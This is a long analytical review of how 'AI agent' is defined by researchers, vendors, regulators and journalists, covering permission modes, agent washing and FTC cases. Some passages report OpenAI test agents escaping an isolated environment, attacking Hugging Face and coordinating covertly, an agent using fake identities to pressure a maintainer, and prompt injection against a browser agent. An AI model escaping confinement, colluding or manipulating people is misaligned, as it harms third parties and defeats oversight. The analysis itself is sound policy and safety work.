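The classification depends on whether the program calls an LLM while it runs, not on whether AI helped to make it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, found that 8 of 13 business platforms offer AI help with design, so a model could help to write a program that never calls one when it runs. Once the supplier has said whether the program calls an LLM, the only remaining dispute is whether to reserve the word "agent" for programs that use a model, and writing "LLM agent" avoids most of that dispute.

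### Whether reading the web counts as acting

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude decides when to search and can search several times within one request. Anthropic calls this a "server-side agentic loop", and its sample code allows up to ten searches. The chatbot therefore passes the engineers' test. It also directs its own process, though with one tool it can choose only whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop.

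Staufer and colleagues leave such chatbots out of their index of agents. To be included, a system must be able to choose tools, write to a computer, and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself. Claude with ten searches could make enough tool calls, but it can't write to a computer. Staufer and colleagues describe web search in ChatGPT and Claude as mostly retrieval and summary.

By contrast, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* counts fetching information from a website as an action, along with clicking a button. Kevin Feng worked on both papers, and it seems unlikely that he changed his mind about what a search does. An index of products with real influence needs a narrower definition than an essay about the roles of users.

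Reading a web page can have effects beyond retrieving information. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to Codex, the default search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, while a "live" setting fetches the actual pages, which sends requests to other people's servers. Staufer and colleagues report attacks on Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, in which hostile pages could pass commands to the agent or web addresses could extract data from connected services. For security purposes, live reading should count as an action, whatever the product is called.

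Classifying a product requires a list of its tools and what each can change outside the conversation. If the tools can't change anything there, people who know this can still disagree about whether looking something up counts as acting. OpenAI's definition is similarly ambiguous, because a search and a summary may count as work done for the user or only as an answer to a question.

The research product raises the same doubt because its result is a report, but its lead agent also sends messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, and gives sending messages to other agents as an example. By that definition, the lead agent acts even if it never changes a file. Benthall and Clark compare splitting a job among several "agents" to splitting a program into subroutines, which would make the messages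 internal to one program. Whether the messages count as actions depends on whether one treats the subagents as part of the lead agent's environment or as part of the same system.

The subagents could also pass the independence test. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a subagent can work independently for a user that is a program. A company that advertises work done "for users" presumably means customers, though.

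### Whether approval at every step disqualifies a system

If the programmer with the failing discount test has to approve each edit and command, the model still proposes every step, so the agent directs its own process as much as before. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is still an agent, but a less autonomous one.

Most of the descriptions reviewed in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) imply that an agent can take at least one step without input from the user. Claude Code meets this condition even in Manual mode, its setting for step-by-step approval. According to Anthropic, the program then stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, so it can still read the project's files without approval. The index by Staufer and colleagues is stricter. It requires a system that can perform the majority of tasks independently and needs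 its user only for critical decisions, which excludes an agent that has to ask about everything.

How much approval restricts an agent also depends on how the person responds to the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans when the model presents a whole plan. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve without reading. However, it was arguing for fewer prompts, and careful reviewers might also have approved nearly all of the commands because most were probably harmless. Either way, a programmer who approves every request gets the same edits as one who turned the prompts off, but has to wait longer for them.

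The settings show which steps need approval, but finding out whether a person influenced the work requires a record of the decisions. Codex can export one if the user turns this on, showing whether each tool call went ahead and whether a person or a setting decided. Even with the settings and the record, the judgment depends on whether "independently" means without guidance or without permission. In manual mode, a system can work for long stretches without guidance but hardly ever acts without permission.

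### Whether design or performance should decide

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring a system from its orchestration code, the code that runs the agent, without giving it any tasks. This costs less than watching the agent work and avoids the risk that it does damage. Staufer and colleagues judged their 30 products from public documents and demonstrations, without running experiments. Yet they require an agent to be "reliably capable" of three tool calls, and documents are only indirect evidence of how reliably a product performs.

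Bent warns against relying on architecture alone, because one system can meet her threshold while another with a similar design does not. She calls LLMs with tools a "significant edge case" that may qualify if their tools have a real effect and they track state and pursue goals. Benthall and Clark care mainly about whether the finished application works for the people who depend on it. They doubt that tests of the underlying model can establish this, because errors compound from step to step.

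Performance is an awkward basis for a definition, though, because it varies so much within one product. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. In the months up to February 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but at the peak in January one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If a definition required ten minutes of unaided work, Claude Code would have met it only occasionally. Anthropic admits that duration is a rough measure, since a better model may finish the same job sooner.

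Or suppose a coding agent botches nine repairs out of ten. An engineer will call it a bad agent, while a manager who wanted work done may say it isn't an agent at all. Both can check the code or the logs for the loop, and measure how often it succeeds in a trial on named tasks. They disagree about whether "agent" only describes how a system is designed or also implies that it works well. Most nouns still apply to things that work badly, as a clock that runs slow is still a clock. Design therefore seems the better basis for the word "agent", provided that nobody takes the word as evidence that the system works.

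### How permissions change the category

Claude Code can move between columns of the table while it is running. In a terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to switch the permission mode, and the program, the model and the task stay the same. With the discount bug, the modes described by Anthropic would work like this:

| Mode | Uses tools in a loop | Can change the faulty line | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
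| Plan | Yes | Normally not until the user approves the plan | To approve the plan |
| Manual | Yes | Yes, with approval | For most edits and commands |
| Accept edits | Yes | Yes | For many commands, but not for edits within the project |
| Auto | Yes | Yes | Seldom, because a second model reviews actions |

Engineers who define an agent by its loop would count all four rows as agents. In plan mode, the program reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, so it lacks the lasting effect on its environment that Bent requires and the write access that Staufer and colleagues require. In auto mode, it has both and works independently. In manual mode, if a script starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard, the program denies calls that need approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them.

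Codex has separate controls for what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. With one combination, the agent can read files but not change anything, and it never asks for permission. This is close to the reverse of Manual mode in Claude Code, where the agent can change a great deal but seldom without permission. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools, and "autonomy" for how far the designers let the agent operate without its user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background has low agency and high autonomy.

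In Claude in Chrome, the user can approve each action, leave approval to an automatic check, or skip all approvals. Anthropic prohibits some actions in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. The agent can therefore compare train fares independently but can't buy the ticket, so whether it "works independently" depends on the task. Comet is less adjustable. Staufer and colleagues found that users can't easily step in while it is carrying out a request.

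Business products have such settings too. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building workflow agents, requires approval for actions by default. The customer can change this when creating an agent, and an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. Two companies using Breeze could therefore truthfully give opposite answers about whether their agents act alone.

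Many Claude Code users change its permission settings. In Anthropic's study from February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. By that summer, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and later extended it to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, where sessions still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. The same version of Claude Code may therefore start with more independence in a design studio than in a hospital.

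## Products sold as agents and how official bodies define the term

Buyers usually hear a product called an agent in a sales pitch, long before they see its code, logs or permission settings. Some sellers exploit this by marketing chatbots, assistants or scripted automation as agents when they lack the abilities the word implies, a practice known as agent washing. In a widely quoted estimate from June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) said that "only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real".

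### The 130 "real" vendors

According to Gartner, many vendors had simply rebranded existing products, including robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of steps in other programs). But in its press release, Gartner didn't name the 130 vendors, explain what made them real, or say how many vendors it examined. "Thousands" is vague, since 130 would be 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but 1.6% of 8,000. Gartner referred its clients to a longer report on choosing uses for agents, so the public can't tell what method, if any, Gartner used to get the number.

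Gartner (2025) came closer to a criterion that August, when it wrote that assistants become agents once they can perform "complex, end-to-end tasks". The shop's five-step workflow handles a refund end to end, from the customer's message to the reply, so whether it qualifies depends on what counts as complex. In June, Gartner had forecast that 33% of enterprise software applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028. In August, it forecast that up to 40% would include "task-specific agents" by 2026. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless some task-specific agents don't count as agentic AI, a distinction that would matter a good deal in any count of real vendors.

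Some news outlets changed the claim when they repeated it. A Reuters story carried by the Cyprus Mail (2025) kept the word "vendors", but ITPro wrote of 130 real "products", and PYMNTS's *How to Recognize ‘Agent Washing’ Before AI Leaves You out to Dry* referred to "systems". These words aren't interchangeable, because one vendor can sell several products, some of them agents and some not.

Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The deadline is still a year away, and even an accurate forecast wouldn't show how common agent washing is, because a company may cancel a project with a genuine agent that costs too much, or keep a mislabelled chatbot that answers questions well.

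The release includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees from January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% said it had invested conservatively, 8% said it had invested nothing, and 31% were waiting or unsure. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of companies that had invested, because the attendees chose to take part, were probably keener on new software than most managers, and may include several people from the same company. The poll also doesn't measure agent washing, since an attendee whose company had bought a relabelled chatbot could honestly have reported an investment in agentic AI.

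Gartner sells advice to buyers, who need more of it if most vendors are fakes. It also sells to technology providers, many of whom would presumably prefer a more favorable estimate. These commercial interests conflict, but they are still a good reason to want the criteria published.

### A verdict on the models of 2025

Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the June release, said most agentic products lacked significant value because "current models" weren't mature enough to achieve complex business goals autonomously or follow nuanced instructions over time. She was judging what the products could do, so a vendor could have built a standard tool loop on a 2025 model and still fallen short. If the models were the problem, it is unclear what the 130 real vendors were doing differently.

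That verdict quickly became outdated. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The evaluation group METR later reported that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate. The attack required long and complicated work that no person was directing, although breaking into a company isn't a business goal.

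In May 2026 Gartner (2026) issued a narrower update, warning of agent washing in supply chain planning software. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx said most "agentic" features in these products interpreted questions, made recommendations or held conversations, but did not change how companies made decisions. He said any vendor promising fully autonomous planning before 2027 was overstating what was possible. The release contains no new count of vendors. Its warning could be right even if models have become much better, because a seller can put a very capable model into a product that only lets it chat.

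Some of the confusion would remain even if every label were accurate. Philip Carter of the research firm IDC told IT Brew (2025) that vendors were adopting agent strategies so quickly that some buyers felt overwhelmed by the number of products and pricing models.

An independent audit in which researchers bought and tried a sample of products would be better evidence than any of this. The index by Staufer and colleagues is probably the closest public work, but it involved no experiments and included only products that already met its definition, so it can't show how many products sold as agents fail to meet it. In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that a government agency was preparing guidelines for testing agentic applications, which could make such audits easier to compare.

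### Tests a buyer can run

Suppose a vendor demonstrates a refund system to a shop owner by typing a complaint about a cracked kettle, with a valid order number. The screen shows an order lookup, a payment and a polite reply. A workflow and an agent would look the same here, because the vendor picked a case that the workflow's fixed path can handle.

The American advertising industry's self-regulator has listed misleading demonstrations as a recurring problem. Fleischaker (2026), in *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later*, describes its concern as promotional content that implies a level of performance the AI can't consistently deliver. The regulator also objected to advertisements for unreleased features and to productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

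The owner will learn more by choosing the inputs. Gartner's May release names three abilities that many planning products lack: they don't independently "re-sequence objectives, negotiate trade-offs or adapt execution logic". For the shop, these could become the following trials:

| What the buyer does | Likely response of a fixed workflow | Likely response of a capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps two digits in the order number | Stops, or asks for the number again if someone wrote that branch | Searches by email address and finds the kettle |
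| Disconnects the order database for a minute | Stops or follows a preset fallback | Tries again, uses another tool or passes the case to an employee |
| Asks for a replacement instead, after the lookup but before the payment | Pays the refund anyway or starts again | Drops the refund and checks the stock |
| Has two customers ask for the last kettle, one of whom needs it by Friday | Serves whoever wrote first | Compares the two requests and proposes a solution |
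| Sends the same request twenty times | Takes the same steps in the same order | May vary the steps |

No single trial is conclusive. A workflow passes the first if its programmer thought of mistyped numbers, and a real agent with a weak model may fail it. Several unrelated surprises work better, provided the vendor hasn't seen them beforehand. Suppose a workflow's branches happen to cover 30% of the surprises a buyer might invent, while an agent copes with 80%. The chance of passing at least three out of four is:

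4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

With *p* = 0.3 this comes to about 8%, and with *p* = 0.8 to about 82%. If the owner required all four, the workflow would pass less than 1% of the time, but the agent would also fail more than half the time. These percentages are made up, and the formula assumes that success on one surprise doesn't affect the chance of success on another.

The owner should run the trials on a copy of the shop's system that holds no real money, and nobody from the vendor should operate it, since they could quietly handle the difficult cases themselves. The logs are also worth requesting because they often show which kind of system it is. A vendor who refuses to share them may have legitimate secrets, but the owner then has only the trials as evidence.

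Showing that a system is reliable takes many more attempts. If it handles twenty refunds without a mistake, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, because a system with that rate would get twenty in a row right about one time in twenty. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 refunds without a mistake.

An owner who only needs to process routine refunds may find that the workflow performs better in this longer trial. Gartner recommends agents for work that requires decisions, automation for routine workflows and assistants for simple retrieval. Buying the workflow is reasonable unless the seller has based its price on an employee's salary because it is called an agent.

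### What the FTC has punished

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought several cases over claims about AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the legal standard is that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Fleischaker notes that the FTC applies the same standard when the customer is a business, as most buyers of agents are.

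DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint alleging that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check the quality of the chatbot's legal work. In January 2025, the commissioners approved a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

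The case against Air AI, a company in Arizona, is more relevant to the dispute about agents. The company sold software that held telephone conversations. It claimed the software could "autonomously take actions" in more than 5,000 applications and "do the entire job of a full time agent" (meaning a person in a call centre) without training or management. A package of coaching and software cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a licence to resell the software cost $25,000 to $100,000.

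The FTC's August 2025 *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* put customers' losses at roughly $19 million. According to the FTC, some customers never received the conversational software. Those who did found that it often couldn't place a call, schedule an appointment or record an email address, and that they had to script an answer to every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months building a test agent to discuss floor plans for a building company. It read stage directions aloud, hung up on people who had just answered the phone, and made up answers to questions he hadn't scripted.

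The need for scripted answers suggests a fixed path and the invented answers suggest a language model, but neither shows whether the model chose tools in a loop, as an agent in the engineers' sense would. The FTC didn't need to find out, because its charges didn't depend on whether the product was an agent. It charged the company with making false claims about performance, earnings and refunds, and with failing to provide documents that sellers of business opportunities owe their customers.

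Air AI settled with the FTC in 2026. The proposed order included an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. It would require them to pay $50,000 and ban them from selling business opportunities.

In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders in a similar case, though it didn't involve an agent. The orders require Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they advertised as AI-powered. Fleischaker writes that the FTC began more than a dozen cases associated with "AI washing" in 2025, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and early 2026. They presumably used different criteria, so the totals are a poor measure of how much deception there is.

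### False claims and a disputed word

A company that sells the shop's five-step workflow as an "AI agent" may keep every promise about cost, speed and the number of refunds it settles. A customer who expected software that chooses its own steps could still feel cheated. To prove deception, the customer would have to show that a reasonable buyer takes "agent" to mean such software, and that the difference affects the decision to buy. The seller could reply that Google calls its flows agents, and that an agent in OpenAI's software for programmers may have no tools.

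The DoNotPay case shows that a label can count as a performance claim when people broadly agree on what it implies. Most people would expect a "robot lawyer" to do legal work about as well as a lawyer. "Agent" has no comparable benchmark, and neither DoNotPay nor Air AI lost money over that word alone. A vendor takes a much larger legal risk by writing "requires zero management", as Air AI did, than by writing "agent". A buyer can avoid the dispute by putting the trials in the contract, such as a requirement that the system settle four out of five requests with mistyped order numbers without an employee's help.

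FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has accused companies of using human-like language about agents to shield themselves from liability, according to *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" In his view, calling software an agent should not change who is responsible for it.

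### Official definitions

Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* quotes its statement that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". The framework instead lists features that agents usually have, such as "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps toward a goal that a user sets. IBM used nearly the same phrase in the 1990s, and Franklin and Graesser's objection that "some degree" is hard to define could apply here too. Singapore's examples of actions include searching the web, so a chatbot that plans a series of searches would count as an agent. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that an update in May added case studies and advice on systems with several agents and on agents from outside suppliers. The framework is guidance for organisations, so its definition can be looser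 than one in a law with penalties.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress by the Congressional Research Service, opens with "Agentic means autonomous, or independent." It then borrows a definition from IBM, a company that sells AI. IBM describes a system that can accomplish a specific goal "with limited supervision" and consists of models that "mimic human decision-making". It contrasts such systems with traditional AI models that "operate within predefined constraints", although Claude Code and Codex also operate within permission settings.

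European and British bodies use different definitions. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares definitions from public bodies in several countries. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. A European Commission report on the market similarly calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system". The EU's AI Act doesn't define the term and covers agents as "AI systems", a category that allows for "varying levels of autonomy". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, acknowledges that there is no legal definition. It uses a working description of a system that combines language models with other tools and can "plan, reason, take actions and learn".

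Osmond and Jego also quote guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales. The New South Wales guidance dates from October 2025, so *Towards Agentic AI Governance* seems wrong to suggest that only Singapore had a formal framework for agents, unless advice to government departments doesn't count as one.

A proposed US law uses a broader definition. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would let people send software agents to shop or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from his office, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules" toward a defined goal. The phrase "preestablished rules" means the definition also covers the scripted automation that Gartner accuses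 vendors of passing off as agents.

Applied to two systems from the earlier comparison, the definitions give these results:

| Source of the definition | Condition that decides the case | Claude Code working alone | Flow that posts a message when an email arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Some independent planning over several steps | Yes | No |
| Congressional Research Service, quoting IBM | Models that reach a goal with limited supervision | Yes, if it seldom needs approval | No |
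| European Data Protection Supervisor | Coordination of several agents | No | No |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Language models with tools, able to plan, act and learn | Doubtful, because of "learn" | No |
| New Zealand's business ministry | Designs its own workflow and uses tools | Yes | No |
| New South Wales | Adapts "continuously through learning" | Doubtful | No |
| Senator Warner's office | Acts toward a goal, autonomously or by fixed rules | Yes | Yes |

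The bill's legal definition differs from the wording in Warner's press release. The bill regulates a "custodial user agent", which a July note by DLA Piper quotes as "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. Since the definition contains the word "agent", it doesn't explain what an agent is. Whether software qualifies depends mostly on the user's permission, so a simple script could probably qualify if a user authorised it properly.

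A bill that Warner introduced on 21 July, which went to a Senate committee, would return the word "agent" to its oldest legal meaning. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the duties in the bill as similar to those of a fiduciary: the agent must follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. These duties would fall on the companies that provide the agents, which would have to register with the FTC. The bill doesn't settle when software can legally bind its user to a purchase.

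### Whether poor definitions leave risky systems uncovered

Osmond and Jego argue that official definitions of agentic AI are so inaccurate that they leave some risky systems unregulated. They object to definitions that attribute human reasoning to models, require several agents, treat autonomy as a matter of degree, or describe stored notes as learning. They want regulators to focus on the loop, the tools and the permissions that developers give a system.

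The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of "agentic AI" requires several agents. But one model with write access to a customer database can do more harm than ten that only exchange messages. If a law imposed safety duties only on systems that meet this definition, a company could avoid them by using a single agent.

But their survey includes no such law. A poor definition leaves a system uncovered only if legal duties depend on that definition and no broader rule applies. The Supervisor's text is a technical description without legal force, and Osmond and Jego accept that the AI Act would treat an agent as an AI system. They also claim that regulators create a safe harbour for less autonomous agents by defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems, but none of the definitions they quote mentions those levels. For Singapore, they examine a general AI framework from 2020. Singapore's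 framework for agents, published two months before their paper, does not require several agents.

Their own proposed definition has some of the same faults. It describes a system that works by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" with "minimal human intervention". "Perceiving" and "planning" are the kind of human terms they criticise, and "minimal" is a matter of degree. Claude Code in manual mode might not meet their definition, because a person approves most of its changes.

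They also maintain that a system's purpose can't become too wide on its own, because its instructions and tools strictly limit it. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against this. OpenAI meant to confine its agents to an isolated environment, but they got out by exploiting unintended weaknesses. Regulating permissions is still sensible, but regulators can't assume that the permissions will hold.

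The paper is more persuasive on who is responsible. The AI Act divides duties between the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. Suppose a shop downloads a free model, adds a tool loop and lets it change the customer database. Osmond and Jego argue that the Act doesn't make clear who is responsible for what the combination does. If they are right, a better definition of "agent" wouldn't help much, since people could agree that the shop has built an agent and still disagree about who its provider is.

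The definition in Warner's bill leaves a gap. The bill is written for agents that enter platforms through a separate interface, where they identify themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, as Claude in Chrome does. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, only agents that used the separate interface would clearly owe their users the new duties.

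Other legal gaps are unrelated to the definition of an agent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that American hacking laws are poorly suited to attacks by agents. The main federal statute requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, and a company whose agents break into one during a test may not have intended the access.

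## How news reports define and describe agents

A reporter's one-line explanation may be the only definition of an agent that most newspaper readers come across. Most of these explanations resemble the companies' definition, in which an agent does work for someone by itself. In The Wall Street Journal's *Everyone's talking about AI agents. Barely anyone knows what they are* (2025), Isabelle Bousquette wrote that people broadly understand agents as "systems that can take some action on behalf of humans", such as buying groceries. O'Brien (2025) wrote in the Associated Press's *What does 'agentic' AI mean?* that agents are "all about taking actions, on their own, on a person's behalf". CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, updated in September 2026, describes agents running errands, such as tidying an inbox or buying heels that suit the customer's budget and taste.

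In the August 2026 PBS NewsHour segment *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Brangham and Norris called agents "basically autonomous software programs that can write computer code". In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) said that they "work on their own to complete tasks directed by humans". Rachel Feltman, who hosts a Scientific American podcast, called them "computer programs designed to autonomously execute tasks". Tuquero and Feltman each added a few sentences of detail, which the table takes into account.

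| Explanation by | Tools | Loop | Permissions | Person who sets the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquette | No | No | No | Implied |
| O'Brien | No | No | No | Implied |
| CBS News | No | No | No | Implied |
| Brangham and Norris | No | No | No | No |
| Tuquero | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Scientific American | Through examples | No | Partly | Yes |

None of the six mentions a loop. NewsHour viewers heard about it only from a guest, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said people had "added loops" so that the systems keep trying until they get something right. The omission does little harm to a general audience, who couldn't tell from the loop whether a program can spend their money.

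Leaving out permissions matters more, because someone who reads that agents act "on their own" can't tell that one product asks before every purchase and another never does. Tuquero comes closest to explaining this when she writes that people give agents resources such as internet access and personal information, and that anyone can set one up by giving a language model tools and instructions. Feltman says that what an agent does depends partly on "how much freedom you give it", an explanation short enough for almost any news story.

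The NewsHour explanation has a different fault, because it describes agents as programs that write code. Ordinary chatbots can do that too, and an agent that books restaurant tables may never write any code.

### The missing definition as a news story

In March 2025, Zeff and Wiggers wrote in TechCrunch that nobody seemed able to agree on what an agent was, and later that month Fortune (2025) repeated their judgement that the term had become "diluted to the point of meaninglessness". According to Slashdot, Zeff and Wiggers found that Salesforce listed six categories of agents. Andrew Ng told TechCrunch that "agents" and "agentic" had had a technical meaning until marketers and a few big companies started using them about a year earlier. His account overstates how settled the technical meaning was. Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions in 1996, and in 2024 Ng himself argued against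 drawing a line between agents and other systems.

Two weeks later, Bousquette reported on the confusion among companies that buy or build agents. Prem Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One, compared it to the old story in which each person touches a different part of an elephant. Tom Coshow, an analyst at Gartner, offered a test based on whether the AI makes a decision and whether it takes action.

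Coshow applied the test to a Capital One chatbot for car dealerships. He counted it as agentic because a language model decides what to show the customer and the chatbot can schedule a test drive. But he also said that software isn't agentic if it simply acts on specific details from a user. If a customer asks to drive the blue hatchback on Saturday at ten, the chatbot already has all the details, so that booking might not count as agentic. Bousquette noted that it was unclear whether looking up company data and answering a question counts as an action. Chatbots with web search raise the same question.

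Coshow also mentioned a poll taken after a Gartner webinar, in which 6% of participants said they had deployed agents. In Gartner's January 2025 poll, 61% had reported at least some investment in agentic AI. The audiences may have differed, and companies invest before they deploy, but some respondents may also have defined "deployed" more strictly than "invested".

*Even a16z VCs say no one really knows* (Bort, 2025), published by TechCrunch in May 2025, reports on a podcast in which partners at Andreessen Horowitz discussed the word "agent". Headlines like this overstate the problem, because Willison and Karpathy each know what they mean by an agent but mean different things. A reader who sees that "no one really knows" what an agent is could reasonably conclude that no one understands the programs themselves.

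### What the AP tells journalists

The *AP Stylebook*, a standard reference for American journalists, has had an entry on "AI agent" since May 2026. According to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026), the entry applies the term to AI systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain the technology's specific use. The same edition advises against using "vibe coding", a slang term for programming with AI, except in quotations. The AP therefore accepts "AI agent" as a normal term but doesn't expect readers to understand it without explanation. A reporter who follows the advice would write "an AI agent that handles refund requests" rather than just "an AI agent".

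The AP had already advised journalists in 2023 to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI systems, and to remember that people with their own biases and aims build these systems (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). In September 2026 the AP put this more bluntly on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand."

*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected objections from people at AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI said AIs clearly do think and understand. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed to an AP film review in which the fictional robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves, and said people routinely use such words without meaning them literally.

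Rozenshtein has a point about the AP's first sentence, but the AP's writing advice doesn't depend on that sentence. An editor who suspects that models do understand things could still prefer "the agent deleted the file" to "the agent wanted to hide the evidence", because a log can confirm the deletion but may not establish the motive. Shevlin's comparison with Optimus Prime is weaker, because filmgoers know that the character is made up, whereas newspaper readers often can't tell which words about a real system are figurative.

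### Four phrases from the Hugging Face coverage

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's employees had chosen the test and started the agents. OpenAI acknowledged in its July statement that they had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Two outside experts told Scientific American that the company seemed to have isolated the test environment poorly, and one thought the monitoring had also been poor, though neither had a full account of the setup. News reports often included at least some of these facts, but their most prominent phrases emphasized other things.

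Both presenters of the NewsHour segment said "so-called agents", which could mean only that the term is new to viewers or could suggest that the programs aren't really agents. The quotation marks in the CBS headline are ambiguous in the same way. The programs used tools for days without anyone approving each step, so they are agents by the engineers' definition and most others. Brangham then called the programs "autonomous" without qualification, although OpenAI had set their task and the conditions under which they worked.

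*OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026) lists several headlines that use the word "rogue," and Newport quotes another from The Hill. WNYC's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, also uses it, although the story mentions the reduced guardrails and the test.

Critics of the word think it protects OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that it lets the company avoid responsibility while presenting its models as extremely powerful. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) says the real lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Ahmed (2026) makes a similar argument about responsibility in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that the agents in "the Anthropic case" were doing exactly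 what people had told them to do. That goes too far if Seth meant the case Ahmed goes on to describe, in which an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The UK's AI Security Institute said the deception in that case had emerged "without specific prompting".

Others defend the word "rogue". In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that OpenAI had told the AI to answer the test question and presumably hadn't told it to leave other companies alone. He still thinks anyone who doesn't see a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. Platformer, a technology newsletter, rejects the idea that the attack was a marketing stunt, because OpenAI lost control of its models and didn't notice for several days.

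A company can lose control of its software because its own precautions were poor, just as a bank can have both a rogue trader and careless managers. But readers know that a rogue trader has motives and may go to prison, and they could apply those ideas to a program. "OpenAI lost control of its agents" is about as short as "OpenAI's agents went rogue". It still conveys that something unexpected happened, and it makes the company the subject.

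If reporters keep the word "rogue", it makes more sense for an agent that breaks a limit someone meant to impose. Tuquero's article gives it a broader meaning. Paraphrasing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, she writes that agents may go rogue when they take actions that their original instructions don't explicitly outline. By that standard, the refund agent goes rogue when it searches by email address for a mistyped order, because nobody told it to. That meaning is too broad, because people use agents largely so that they don't have to spell out every action.

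Tuquero writes that independent research groups "found that hundreds of OpenAI agents conspired to attack Hugging Face". The groups were METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. Summarizing their findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents helped each other cheat and "coordinated" their efforts. "Conspired" is a stronger word because it suggests a secret agreement to do something the participants know is wrong.

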